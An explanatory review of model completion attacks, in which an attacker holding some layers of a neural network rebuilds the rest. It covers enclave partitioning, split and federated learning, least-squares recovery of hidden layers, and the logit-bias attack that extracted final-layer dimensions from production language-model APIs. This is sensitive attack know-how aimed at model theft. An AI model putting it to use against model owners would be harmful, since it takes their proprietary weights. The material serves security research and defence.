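# Model completion attacks: rebuilding a neural network from some of its layers

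## What does it mean to complete a model from some of its layers?

In a model completion attack, someone who has only some of a trained neural network's layers tries to rebuild the whole network. The attacker keeps those layers, replaces the missing ones with new ones, and trains the combined network until it performs about as well as the original. Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of money, data and skill, so both the attacker and the owner want to know how much of these the attacker saves by starting with some of the layers.

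The name comes from *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), in which Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind imagined two parties, Alice and Bob, who train one network together. Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the others, so neither can run the model alone. This protects Alice only if Bob would need a lot of training to recreate her layer. The group therefore asked how much training it takes to restore the original performance, given the entire training set and a subset of the trained parameters. The phrase has another use in federated learning, where several organisations train a model jointly without pooling their data. The "model completion attack" in *VMask* (2025) attaches a new output section to a trained lower section to guess another party's private labels, rather than to recover the model itself.

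### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of functions, F = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1. The input X_0 goes into layer f_1, whose output X_1 goes into f_2, and so on up to f_L, which produces the answer. Each layer contains numbers called weights, which change during training and stay fixed afterward. The vectors X_1, X_2, … that pass between layers are called activations, and they depend on the input.

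Most language models consist of transformer blocks, and papers often count one block as one layer. A block has an attention part, which mixes information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Each part adds its result, g(X), to its input X instead of replacing it, so the output is X + g(X). The path that carries X through unchanged is called the residual connection, or skip connection.

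For example, Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, has 32 blocks, a width of 4,096 (the length of the activation vector at each position) and a feed-forward width of 11,008. In each block, attention uses four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, with about 67 million weights in total. The feed-forward part uses three 4,096 × 11,008 matrices, with about 135 million in total. So one block has about 202 million weights, roughly 3% of the model.

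Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Martic and colleagues call it a "reverse" of completion, since distillation usually produces a smaller model from a whole one, while completion starts from a fragment. Attackers nonetheless use distillation to complete models, by training the missing layers on the full model's outputs.

### What the attacker has and sees

The victim model is the complete original network. The attacker lacks the weights of some of its layers, and I is the set of these withheld layers. All other layers are exposed. The missing share, written f without a subscript, is the number of weights in I divided by the number in the whole model. The surrogate is the network the attacker rebuilds from the exposed layers and trained replacements for the withheld ones.

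Studies usually assume that the attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of all layers, including the withheld ones. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) argues that an attacker can infer it from the exposed part and the model's outputs. Studies usually also assume that the attacker has a public checkpoint, the openly downloadable weights of a related model. This assumption helps the attacker a lot, but it is realistic because many owners fine-tune such a checkpoint on private data. An attacker who downloads the same checkpoint can fill in the missing layers with weights that may already be close to the right ones. Without a checkpoint, the replacement layers start with random weights.

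Attackers also differ in what they can observe while the victim model runs. Some see nothing and must rely on their own data. Some see only final labels ("cat"), and others see output probabilities, which carry more information because they also show how the model ranks the wrong answers. The best-placed attackers see boundary activations, the vectors that enter or leave the withheld layers. Attackers who have the exposed layers often have this access too, because when those layers run on the attacker's own processor, their inputs and outputs pass through memory the attacker can read. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker of this kind.

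| Study | Replacements start from | Seen of the running victim model | Training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martic and colleagues | random weights | nothing | the entire original training set |
| Zhang and colleagues | a public checkpoint | final labels | queries numbering under 1% of the training set |
| Huang and colleagues | random weights | full outputs and the withheld part's outputs | 51,000 general examples, in some tests up to 500,000 |

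These are three quite different opponents, and a defence that holds against one of them may fail against another.

Model completion overlaps with model extraction. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) defines model extraction as an attack in which the adversary can only query the model and knows none of its parameters. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of hosted models, divides such attacks into exact extraction, which recovers parameters, and functional imitation, which trains a cheaper model on the outputs. The survey also lists attacks that recover fine-tuned classification layers when the attacker knows the public encoder underneath. These are completion attacks, although the survey doesn't call them that.

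Queries can even recover a whole layer exactly or nearly exactly. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how Carlini and colleagues recovered the final projection layer of production language models. That layer turns a vector of length h into a much longer list of scores, one for each possible next token (word or word fragment). All the score lists therefore lie in an h-dimensional subspace, and a standard matrix decomposition of enough of them reveals both h and the layer's weights, up to a linear change of basis. Withholding only this layer therefore gives little protection if the owner returns full scores.

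Recovering a user's inputs is a separate problem from completing a model. Model inversion attacks start from access to a trained model and try to reconstruct the data that went into it. Slalom (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), a system built to speed up secure hardware, keeps only the user's data secret. The untrusted processor can read every weight, so Zhang and colleagues left Slalom out of their tests.

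Lastly, an attacker who collects every layer doesn't need to train anything. The danger is greatest where many machines share a model and an attacker can leave and rejoin under new names. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) calculate the odds for an attacker who controls a fraction p of the machines, when the model has S stages with R copies each and the network assigns machines at random. The chance that the attacker has held every stage at some point within T time steps is [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S. With p = 0.001, R = 10 and S = 20, that is about 0.01% after 100 steps and 99.9% after 1,000.

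### Four ways to hold part of a model

More and more models run on phones, cameras and vehicles. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 works, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) attribute the shift to better privacy, shorter delays and lower bandwidth use. But running a model on the device also exposes its owner to theft, because whoever has the device can try to read the weights out of its memory. Half of the defences in the review address such theft.

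One such defence is the enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of hardware whose memory and computation are inaccessible to everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. An enclave can also sign a statement of which code it is running, so a remote party can check it before sending secrets. This is called attestation.

For years, speed was the obstacle to running a whole model inside the enclave. Tramèr and Boneh found that an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) had at least 50 times the throughput of an Intel SGX enclave on image classifiers. Such enclaves had 128 MB of protected memory, while the classifier VGG16 takes about 550 MB, so the enclave had to keep moving encrypted data in and out. Running several threads at once brought no noticeable gain, and the enclave ran on a desktop CPU, which is slower than a GPU even without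 an enclave. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues still put the slowdown at up to 50 times. Enclave partitioning reduces this slowdown by running only some layers inside the enclave and the rest on a fast processor that the attacker can read. Zhang and colleagues attacked this arrangement in their benchmark.

Newer hardware has weakened the case for this compromise. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran entire Llama 2 models inside Intel enclaves and lost under 10% of throughput, though the loss reached 12–24% when a model was spread over two processor sockets. On Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU with its own enclave mode, they lost 4–8%, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the later H200. These figures are consistent with the factor of 50 because Tramèr and Boneh compared a CPU enclave with an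 unprotected GPU, while Chrapek and colleagues compared each chip with and without protection. Speed is therefore no longer much of a reason to leave layers exposed in a data centre, but the trade-off remains on phones, which lack GPUs like the H100.

In on-premises deployment, by contrast, the vendor exposes layers on purpose. Huang and colleagues consider customers such as hospitals, which are not allowed to send patient data to an outside service and want to adapt a model to their own work. Because the vendor does not want to hand over all the weights, the researchers propose locking a few layers in secure hardware at the customer's site and leaving the rest open for fine-tuning. Each additional locked layer makes the model harder to copy but leaves the customer less to adapt.

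A model can also be split across many machines that each serve a few consecutive layers. Alice and Bob are the smallest example. Petals, a working system of this kind, runs large models on volunteers' computers. By design, participants hold their own layers unencrypted and receive activations from their neighbours. Long and colleagues say Petals has no mechanism against extraction, and they propose random transforms that change over time, so that layers from different moments no longer fit together.

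The last way to end up with only some of a model's layers is to steal the model and get only partway through. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the numbers it processes, and correlation power analysis uses many recordings of it, called traces, to test guesses about secret values. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack under ideal conditions, with no measurement noise. The number of traces needed grew exponentially with depth. For the image classifier VGG-11, 500 were enough to approximate the second layer, 1,000 the third, 2,000 the fourth and 5,000 the fifth. For the 21-layer ResNet-18, even 200,000 were not enough for the whole network. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million.

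An attacker of this kind ends up with the early layers and can tell where the recovery broke down, because the best guess for a weight stops standing out from the other guesses. Qaiss and colleagues then kept the recovered layers, reset the rest and trained the whole network on labelled images. The more layers they had recovered, the less data they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the victim model's accuracy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an intruder who must smuggle weights out over a network slowly to avoid detection. It makes the common assumption that a partial haul is "far less valuable than full exfiltration". Whether that is true depends on how hard it is to complete the model from the stolen part.

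### Measures and baselines

Accuracy is the share of test questions that the surrogate gets right. Fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the victim model, right or wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate may agree on as few as 80% of inputs if they make their errors on different ones. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes thieves, who want a working product and so care about accuracy, from attackers who need fidelity because they want a replica for finding the victim model's weak points. According to the same paper, attacks that rely on training cannot achieve perfect fidelity, because even the small randomness of GPU arithmetic prevents two training runs from producing identical models.

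For language models, Huang and colleagues use the distillation ratio, R(I), which is the surrogate's expected benchmark score when the layers in I are withheld, divided by the victim model's score. A ratio of 1 means that the surrogate's expected score equals the victim's on that benchmark.

The distillation ratio measures the quality reached with a given effort, while the excludability ratio of Long and colleagues measures the effort needed to reach a given quality. The excludability ratio is the compute needed to obtain an equivalent model by attack, divided by the compute needed to train the original, where "equivalent" means equal performance within a stated tolerance. They consider anything above 0.1 very likely to be out of reach for individual attackers. That is plausible for the enormous models they have in mind, but if a model was cheap to train, an individual could afford a tenth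 of its training compute.

Martic and colleagues used an earlier version of this measure, MC-hardness, which divides the amount of training needed to recover the model by the amount originally used to train it, and runs from 0 to 1. For two image classifiers with a single layer or block reset, full recovery took about 40% of the original training, and partial recovery often took far less. They warned that faster retraining methods probably exist. Any measured excludability ratio has the same limitation. It is based on the best attack tried so far, so the true figure could be lower but not higher.

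These numbers mean little without two baselines for comparison. The first is the victim itself, which the attacker can copy exactly if every layer is exposed. The second is the black-box baseline, the result of stealing the model through queries alone when every layer is withheld. Withholding layers cannot protect the model better than this, and the black-box baseline is seldom zero. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the image classifier ResNet18, the victim had 96% accuracy and the black-box baseline was 20% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On the face dataset UTKFace, the figures were 91% and 45%. A surrogate with 50% accuracy would have covered about 40% of the distance from the black-box baseline to the victim on CIFAR-10, but only about 10% on UTKFace.

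Language benchmarks have the same problem. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, Huang and colleagues measured a distillation ratio of roughly 0.6 for Llama 2 70B with every layer withheld, about what guessing would give. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, the ratio was nearly zero. The lower baseline also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Zhang and colleagues allowed very few, and an attacker with more could get further even against a completely withheld model.

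## How does an attacker train the missing layers?

Completing a model takes only ordinary training. The attacker runs examples through the surrogate, uses a loss function to measure how wrong its answers are, and changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss (gradient descent). The result depends mostly on choices the attacker makes beforehand: the replacement's architecture and starting weights, the examples and answers to train on, and which weights to change.

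### The architecture

The replacement's input vectors must be the same length as the output of the layer before the gap, and its output vectors must be the same length as the input of the layer after it. The attacker can get both lengths from the exposed layers but may have to guess the structure in between.

Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, measured how a wrong guess about the missing layers' architecture affects the surrogate's accuracy. Their pseudo-client attack targets split learning, in which a client with private data runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. During training, the client sends its boundary activations to the server, usually along with the labels. The server already holds the later layers, so the attack trains a replacement for the client's. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the victim model was 99.1% accurate. The surrogate reached 97.2% when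 the replacement had the client's true architecture, 97.1% when it was more complex, and only 73.6% when it was simpler. On CIFAR-10, guessing too simple an architecture lowered accuracy by little more than a percentage point, and using a different type of layer lowered it by about four points.

An attacker who is unsure of the right size should therefore choose a larger one, unless data is scarce. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) copied three CIFAR-10 classifiers without having any of their layers, using only the labels that the classifiers returned. Copies with the ResNet-18 architecture were more accurate than copies with the larger ResNet-34 when the attacker made 1,000 queries, but less accurate with 45,000.

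### The starting weights

An attacker can always initialize the missing layers with random weights, but this is a poor starting point because the exposed layers after the gap then receive vectors unlike any in their training.

A public checkpoint is a better starting point, and the attacker can check whether it is the right one by comparing its layers with the exposed ones. If they are almost identical, the withheld layers have probably not changed much either, unless the owner fine-tuned only those.

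Good starting weights should help most when data is scarce, and results from Oliynyk and colleagues are consistent with this. Their ResNet-18 copies started from public weights trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, while their copies with a smaller architecture, SimpleNet, started from random weights. After 1,000 queries to the same victim, the ResNet-18 copy was 82.3% accurate and the SimpleNet copy 50.4%. After 45,000 queries, they were 95.3% and 90.5% accurate. The difference in architecture explains some of the gap.

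An attacker without a suitable checkpoint can borrow from the exposed layers on either side of the gap. The best evidence for this comes from a repair method. When a large language model trains on many machines, all those that hold one stage (a run of consecutive layers) may drop out, and those layers are then lost. Engineers usually prepare for this by saving copies of the model at intervals (checkpointing) or by having each machine also store and run the next machine's stage (redundant computation). CheckFree, which Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, proposed, does neither. It fills the lost stage i with a weighted average of its neighbours:

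W_i = (ω_{i−1} W_{i−1} + ω_{i+1} W_{i+1}) / (ω_{i−1} + ω_{i+1}), where ω_j = ‖∇W_j‖²

Here W_j is the weights of stage j, and ∇W_j is the latest gradient of the loss with respect to them. A large gradient means that a stage is still far from converged, so it counts for more in the average, and the new stage can take over part of its function. CheckFree then raises the new stage's learning rate by 10% and continues training.

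Blagoev and colleagues compared four ways to refill a lost stage in a 500-million-parameter model at a 16% failure rate. Random weights did worst, copying the previous stage did much better, a plain average did better still, and the gradient-weighted average did best.

They then tested CheckFree on Llama-type models with 124 million, 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest had 12 layers in four stages and the others had 24 layers in six, so each failure removed about three or four layers. The table shows how many hours the 500-million-parameter model needed to reach a fixed loss at three different hourly chances of losing a stage. CheckFree+ is an extended version of CheckFree.

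| Recovery method | 5% per hour | 10% per hour | 16% per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpointing | 558 | 622 | 634 |
| Redundant computation | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| CheckFree | 368 | 406 | 563 |
| CheckFree+ | 355 | 368 | 461 |

CheckFree was faster than redundant computation until failures became very frequent. After 30,000 training steps at a 16% failure rate, the largest model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.6 on web text, compared with 16.1 for a model trained without failures.

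Averaging fails for the first and last stages. Each has only one neighbour and a different function from the middle stages, so replacing it with a copy of that neighbour makes the model much worse. CheckFree+ addresses this by swapping the first two stages, and the last two, in half of the training batches, so that neighbours learn each other's function. An attacker can't add this afterwards, because the swapping has to happen while the victim model is being trained.

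Blagoev and colleagues also derived a bound on how much a failure slows training. The bound grows with ‖ω₁f_{k+1} + ω₂f_{k−1} − f_k‖², the squared distance between the lost layer's function and a mixture of its neighbours' functions. Averaging should therefore work best where adjacent layers compute similar functions. But the proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and it covers mixing the neighbours' outputs, whereas CheckFree mixes their weights.

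Rebuilding a layer is also harder for an attacker with a finished model than it was in CheckFree, where Blagoev and colleagues had the full training data and the other layers were still learning and could adapt to the new stage. The attacker doesn't know the gradients from the victim model's training either, and would have to estimate them or use a plain average. Even so, averaging takes almost no compute and is probably a better start than random weights for a gap in the middle of a language model. If the victim model descends from a checkpoint the attacker has, copying the layer from that checkpoint should be better still, because the missing layer started as that same layer.

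### The data and the training signal

Let P_c(x) be the probability that the victim model assigns to answer c for input x, and Q_c(x) the surrogate's probability. For a classifier, c is a class. For a language model, it is a possible next token, and the loss also averages over positions in the text. With n examples x_1, …, x_n, the attacker can train on three kinds of answer:

- **True labels y_i:** L_true = −(1/n) Σ_i log Q_{y_i}(x_i)
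- **The victim model's labels ŷ_i**, where ŷ_i is the answer with the highest P_c(x_i): L_label = −(1/n) Σ_i log Q_{ŷ_i}(x_i)
- **The victim model's probabilities:** L_prob = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_c P_c(x_i) log [P_c(x_i) / Q_c(x_i)]

L_prob is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose the victim model rates a photo as 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% fox. Training on L_label pushes the surrogate towards 100% cat, while training on L_prob pushes it to match all three numbers, so it also learns that the cat has some resemblance to a dog.

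The attacker can train on true labels without access to the running victim model, but someone has to label the data. If the attacker can query the victim model, its answers can serve as labels for any unlabelled images or text. In Orekondy and colleagues' Knockoff Nets, the standard query-based method, the attacker sends inputs to the victim model, records the answers and trains a new network on the pairs. Gao and Zhang point out that this works even if the attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture. To turn this method into a completion attack, the attacker builds the exposed layers into the new network.

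Attackers get better copies by training on the victim model's probabilities than by training on labels. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that compared the two found this. In Gao and Zhang's MNIST example, the attacker had 100 images and no exposed layers. Training on true labels gave 73.5% accuracy, and training on the victim's probabilities gave 82.1%.

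Another weakness of labels from the victim model is that copies trained on them reproduce its mistakes much less often than its correct answers, which matters to an attacker who wants fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues trained copies on 45,000 original images, using the same architectures as the victims. The copies reproduced 95–98% of the victims' correct answers but only 21–51% of their mistakes. A more accurate victim model is therefore easier to copy faithfully, because it makes fewer mistakes.

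The choice of data can matter more than the amount. Oliynyk and colleagues' ResNet-18 copies of their most accurate victim model reached 95.4% accuracy with 45,000 of the original training images, 91.4% with similar public images and 73.8% with images from an image generator. With 1,000 original images, the copies reached 82.6%, well above the result for 45,000 generated ones.

Exposed layers can make up for some gaps in the attacker's data. Gao and Zhang removed every 3 from the attacker's digits. A network trained on the remaining digits alone never recognised a 3. When they kept the server's finished layers and trained only a replacement for the client's layers, the surrogate recognised 79% of the 3s. The server's layers already associated certain features with the digit 3, and the replacement learned to produce those features from the other digits.

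Attackers who can read boundary activations have a fourth signal, since they can train the replacement to reproduce the missing layers' outputs directly.

### The weights to update

The attacker minimises the loss L(W_E, W_I), where W_E denotes the exposed weights and W_I denotes the weights of the replacement. They can minimise it over W_I alone, which keeps the exposed layers frozen, or over both.

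Freezing the exposed layers leaves fewer parameters to fit, so the attacker needs less data, and it prevents training from damaging what those layers already do well. It also saves some computation, because the attacker can run the layers before the gap once and store their outputs, though gradients must still pass back through every layer after the gap. Updating all the layers lets the exposed ones adapt to an imperfect replacement, but with little data the network may memorise the examples.

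The two attacks that shaped this literature used opposite approaches, and neither was compared with the alternative, so their results don't show which is better. Huang and colleagues later tried both approaches on language models.

### Updating everything: labels in federated learning

*Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the use of "model completion" in federated learning. In vertical federated learning, organisations hold different information about the same people. For instance, a car rental company may know which customers turned out to be risky, while a bank knows their finances. Each participant runs a "bottom model" on its own data and sends the outputs to a "top model". The owner of the labels controls the top model and never shares the labels.

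After training, the participant without labels still has its trained bottom model. In Fu and colleagues' attack, this participant adds a few layers with random weights on top and trains the whole stack on a few dozen labelled examples. Because it has so few labels, it uses semi-supervised learning, in which the network also trains on its own guesses for unlabelled examples.

In a test on CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues cut each image in half and gave one half to each participant. With 40 labelled images, the attacker correctly inferred 80.2% of the labels of the 50,000 training images. The full model, which saw both halves, was 82.8% accurate on new images. With random weights in the bottom model, the attack got only 17.0% right, so nearly all of its success came from the trained layers. The attack was 63.0% accurate on new images. The bottom model had learned from the training images' labels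 through the gradients it received, which made those labels easier to recover.

Fu and colleagues also describe an active version, in which the attacker enlarges its own gradients during training so that the top model relies more on the attacker's bottom model. This raised accuracy on the training images to 84.8% but barely changed accuracy on new images.

Later papers kept the term "model completion". *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) credits Fu and colleagues with the attack and lists it among threats to finished models, because the passive version needs no gradients or intermediate results from training. *KDk* (2024), which proposes a defence, uses the term only for the fine-tuning step.

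Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* that the attack's success is largely an illusion. They say bottom models mostly learn features of the data, and the attack works only when the labels happen to match those features. To test this, they regrouped the labels. When the task changed from recognising ten digits to telling odd from even, the reported accuracy of model completion on MNIST fell from 93.9% to 18.7%.

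But most of that fall comes from how they scaled the results. They divided the accuracy on the new task by its chance level (50%) and multiplied by the old task's chance level (10%), so even a perfect attack would have scored only 20%. Without the rescaling, 18.7% becomes 93.3%, almost the same as before.

Their other experiment needs no rescaling and is more convincing. They moved the boundary between the bottom and top models so that the attacker held three fewer layers. On CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy fell from 43.2% to 29.2%, while the full model stayed at about 60%. On MNIST, it fell only from 96.5% to 93.9%. Holding fewer layers does hurt the attacker, but only slightly on an easy task.

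### Updating only the replacement: the pseudo-client attack

Gao and Zhang kept the exposed layers frozen. In the basic version of their attack, the server waits until normal training ends and then connects a replacement with random weights, the "pseudo-client", to its own layers. It feeds in a small labelled dataset, computes L_true, and changes only the pseudo-client's weights. This version doesn't use the client's activations.

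The full version trains the pseudo-client while the real client is still learning. At each step, the server picks examples with the same labels as the client's current batch and uses its current layers to update the pseudo-client. Gao and Zhang found that training with these successive unfinished versions of the model produced a better pseudo-client than training with the finished one. The server's layers still learn only from the real client's data, so the client sees nothing unusual. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, note that such passive attacks are harder to detect than those that interfere with training.

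The table gives accuracy in percent when the client holds the first two layers or blocks. In the third column, the attacker has no exposed layers and trains an entire network on the same few images.

| Data and victim model | Attacker's images per class | No exposed layers | Basic version | Full version | Victim model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 5 | 63.4 | 91.7 | 96.9 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 250 | 74.2 | 85.6 | 89.5 | 93 |
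| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNet | 10 | 13.6 | 69.8 | 73.5 | about 80 |

Only someone who takes part in the training can use the full version, so an attacker with a finished model, such as one on a phone or a customer's server, is limited to the basic version. The attack also weakens as more layers are missing. On Tiny ImageNet, the full version's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 68.6% as the client's share rose from one layer to four.

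In *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021), an earlier attack on split learning, the attacking server needs no data of its own. It searches for the client's weights and inputs at the same time, using the boundary activations and knowledge of the client's architecture. With two client layers on CIFAR-10, Gao and Zhang report 22.1% accuracy for UnSplit and 78.6% for their own attack. The comparison favours their attack, which had 50 labelled images per class and a much more accurate victim model. Erdoğan and colleagues also showed that if the client withholds only the output layer to hide its labels, the server can infer the labels perfectly.

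*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) classifies the pseudo-client attack as "functionality stealing" and lists its assumptions: the server knows the task, uses the same optimiser as the client and has suitable public data.

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) objects that the attack depends on part of the client's private data, which split learning exists to protect. That is true of the results in the table, but Gao and Zhang also tried images from the same collection that were not in the client's training set. With 20 such images per class and one client layer on CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 82.8%, about ten points below the victim model. Photographs from ImageNet, which resembled the client's data less, gave worse results.

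A bigger problem is that the networks in the table with no exposed layers started from random weights. Oliynyk and colleagues' ResNet-18 also had no exposed layers, but it was pretrained, and it reached 82% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 original images, or about 100 per class. The basic pseudo-client attack did only slightly better, reaching 85.6% with 250 per class. Where good public weights exist, the table therefore makes the victim model's own layers look more useful than they are. The 82% is also far above the 20% black-box baseline that Zhang and colleagues measured, though they used fewer queries.

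## What can be recovered from the activations at the boundary?

An attacker who trains on labels or output probabilities gets only indirect information about the missing layers, because they measure errors at the final output and must trace them back through all the exposed layers after the gap. The task is easier for an attacker who can record the activations on both sides of the gap. These recordings are examples of the missing layers' inputs and outputs, so the attacker can fit a replacement by ordinary regression, without involving the rest of the network.

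The recordings also contain far more information than labels do. A label is one fact about a whole image, while a single text of 2,048 tokens in a language model of width 4,096 gives the attacker more than eight million output values to fit.

### Who sees both sides

The inputs to the withheld layers are usually easy to get. If exposed layers come before the gap, the attacker can compute these inputs by running any text through the exposed layers. If the gap is at the start of the network, the input is the text or image itself. The outputs are harder to get, because only the victim model can produce them.

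| Setting | Inputs of the withheld layers | Outputs of the withheld layers |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld layers in an enclave, later layers on a processor the attacker can read | visible | visible |
| Only the last layers withheld, owner returns full scores | visible | visible |
| Only the last layers withheld, owner returns labels | visible | only the top answer |
| Model spread over many machines, attacker runs the stages on both sides of the gap | visible | visible |
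| Split learning, attacker runs the server | not visible (private data) | visible |
| Stolen layers, no access to the running model | visible | not visible |

Huang and colleagues' SEM attack on language models uses the outputs of layers locked in secure hardware. To prevent regression, an owner therefore has to conceal the outputs, since concealing the inputs is rarely possible.

### One linear layer

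Suppose the withheld part is a single linear layer with weight matrix W. The attacker records N input vectors of length d as the rows of a matrix X, and the matching outputs as the rows of Y. Then Y = XW, and the attacker looks for the W that minimises the squared error ‖XW − Y‖². If X has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are linearly independent, there is exactly one solution:

Ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

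For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million weights. Each recorded token gives 4,096 equations, so 4,096 linearly independent inputs give as many equations as there are unknowns and, without noise, determine W exactly. Two texts of 2,048 tokens could be enough. A layer with a bias term needs one more input vector.

An input vector that is a linear combination of earlier ones gives the attacker no new information about the layer. If the inputs span only r dimensions, with r < d, the attacker can add any matrix Δ with XΔ = 0 to the solution without changing any recorded output. They therefore learn what the layer does only in those r dimensions.

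Rounding also introduces errors into the recovered weights, because models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic. If the inputs vary little in some direction, so that the corresponding singular value s is small, an error of size e in the outputs becomes an error of about e/s in the weights. Attackers therefore collect more vectors than the minimum. The same calculation can also produce a "bridge" matrix between layers saved at different moments of training.

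*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) used this approach to recover a whole network one layer at a time. It attacked a form of encrypted inference in which the server keeps its model secret and the client its data. The server computes the linear layers on encrypted numbers. The two parties then compute the nonlinear layers together, with each value split between them into two random-looking shares. The client learns only the final label, but it can secretly shift its share, which changes the value.

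In Chen and Fan's attack, the client first finds an input on the border between two classes, where almost any change in the network flips the label. It then subtracts an increasing amount from one positive value before a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) and adds the same amount back afterwards. The two changes cancel until the lowered value reaches zero, so the client learns the original value from the amount at which the label flips. Once the client has found the inputs and outputs of a linear layer this way, it solves the linear equations for the weights.

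For the image classifier ResNet-18, the attack took fewer than 50 queries per weight, with an average error below 0.03%. The network has about 11 million weights, so the attack could still require some 500 million queries in total. The network's depth made no difference because the attack treats each layer separately. Protocols designed to protect against dishonest clients prevent the attack.

### The last layer of a hosted model

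The final layer of a classifier or language model is usually linear, so it is the natural target for least squares. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) attacks text classifiers that consist of a public encoder, such as Google's BERT, and a private classification layer z = Ay + b, where y is the encoder's output and z is the list of class scores. The attacker runs texts through the public encoder to get y, sends the same texts to the victim model to get z, and solves for A and b. BERT-base has a width of 768, so 769 independent texts are enough in theory.

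Most services return probabilities rather than raw scores. This makes the attack only slightly harder, because the difference between two classes' log probabilities equals the difference between their scores. The attacker subtracts the first class's log probability from each of the others and solves for the differences between the classes' weights. The recovered layer may have different weights from the original, but it gives the same probabilities.

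How well this worked depended on whether the owner had changed the encoder. The table shows results for BERT-base on SST-2, where the task is to classify a sentence as positive or negative, and on MNLI, where the task is to identify how two sentences are logically related.

| Task | Encoder | Queries | Victim model's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | frozen | 769 | 75% | 100% |
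| SST-2 | fine-tuned | 1,821 | 91% | 83% |
| MNLI | frozen | 1,536 | 43% | 100% |
| MNLI | fine-tuned | 3,456 | 83% | 44% |

With a frozen encoder, the attacker knows the exact inputs of the private layer. Fine-tuning changes those inputs, so the public encoder only approximates them. The victim models that the attack copied perfectly were poor classifiers. On MNLI, which has three classes, guessing would give 33% accuracy. Owners therefore have good reason to fine-tune, which also weakens this attack.

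An attacker who holds the fine-tuned encoder, however, is in the same position as when the encoder is frozen. An owner who exposes every layer except the last is therefore vulnerable even when the model returns probabilities instead of full scores.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues propose a hybrid attack for attackers who have only the public encoder. The attacker first trains a copy of the whole classifier on the victim model's probabilities, then uses the copy's encoder to solve for the last layer again, which needs no extra queries. When the number of queries was a tenth of the size of the victim model's training set, the second step usually helped, raising accuracy by up to 3 percentage points and fidelity by up to 4. With only about 1,000 to 1,500 queries, it usually didn't help, probably because the copied encoder was still too inaccurate.

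*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) assumes that the attacker has none of the victim model's layers and so doesn't know the last layer's inputs. Its attack therefore recovers the final projection W only up to a change of basis, as WG with an unknown invertible matrix G. The outputs alone can't remove this ambiguity completely, because multiplying W by G and the inputs by G⁻¹ leaves every score the same. At best, the attacker can narrow G down to a rotation. An attacker who holds the other layers can compute the inputs, which removes the ambiguity.

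OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens. Adding a large bias to four tokens pushed them into the top five alongside the most likely token, which revealed their scores relative to it. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave every token's relative score.

The attack cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model, which turned out to have a width of 1,024, and $12 for babbage, with a width of 2,048. The researchers found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it. OpenAI confirmed the widths.

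OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other remedies, Carlini and colleagues suggested removing the logit bias or refusing queries that combine it with log probabilities. Their attack is about ten times cheaper when both are available. Withholding log probabilities isn't enough on its own, because the researchers could still work out the scores by varying the bias and observing which token came out on top.

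They also suggested adding noise to the scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* found that, in a small simulated model, this protects the weights better than the width. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still found the correct width even when the noise was as large as the scores.

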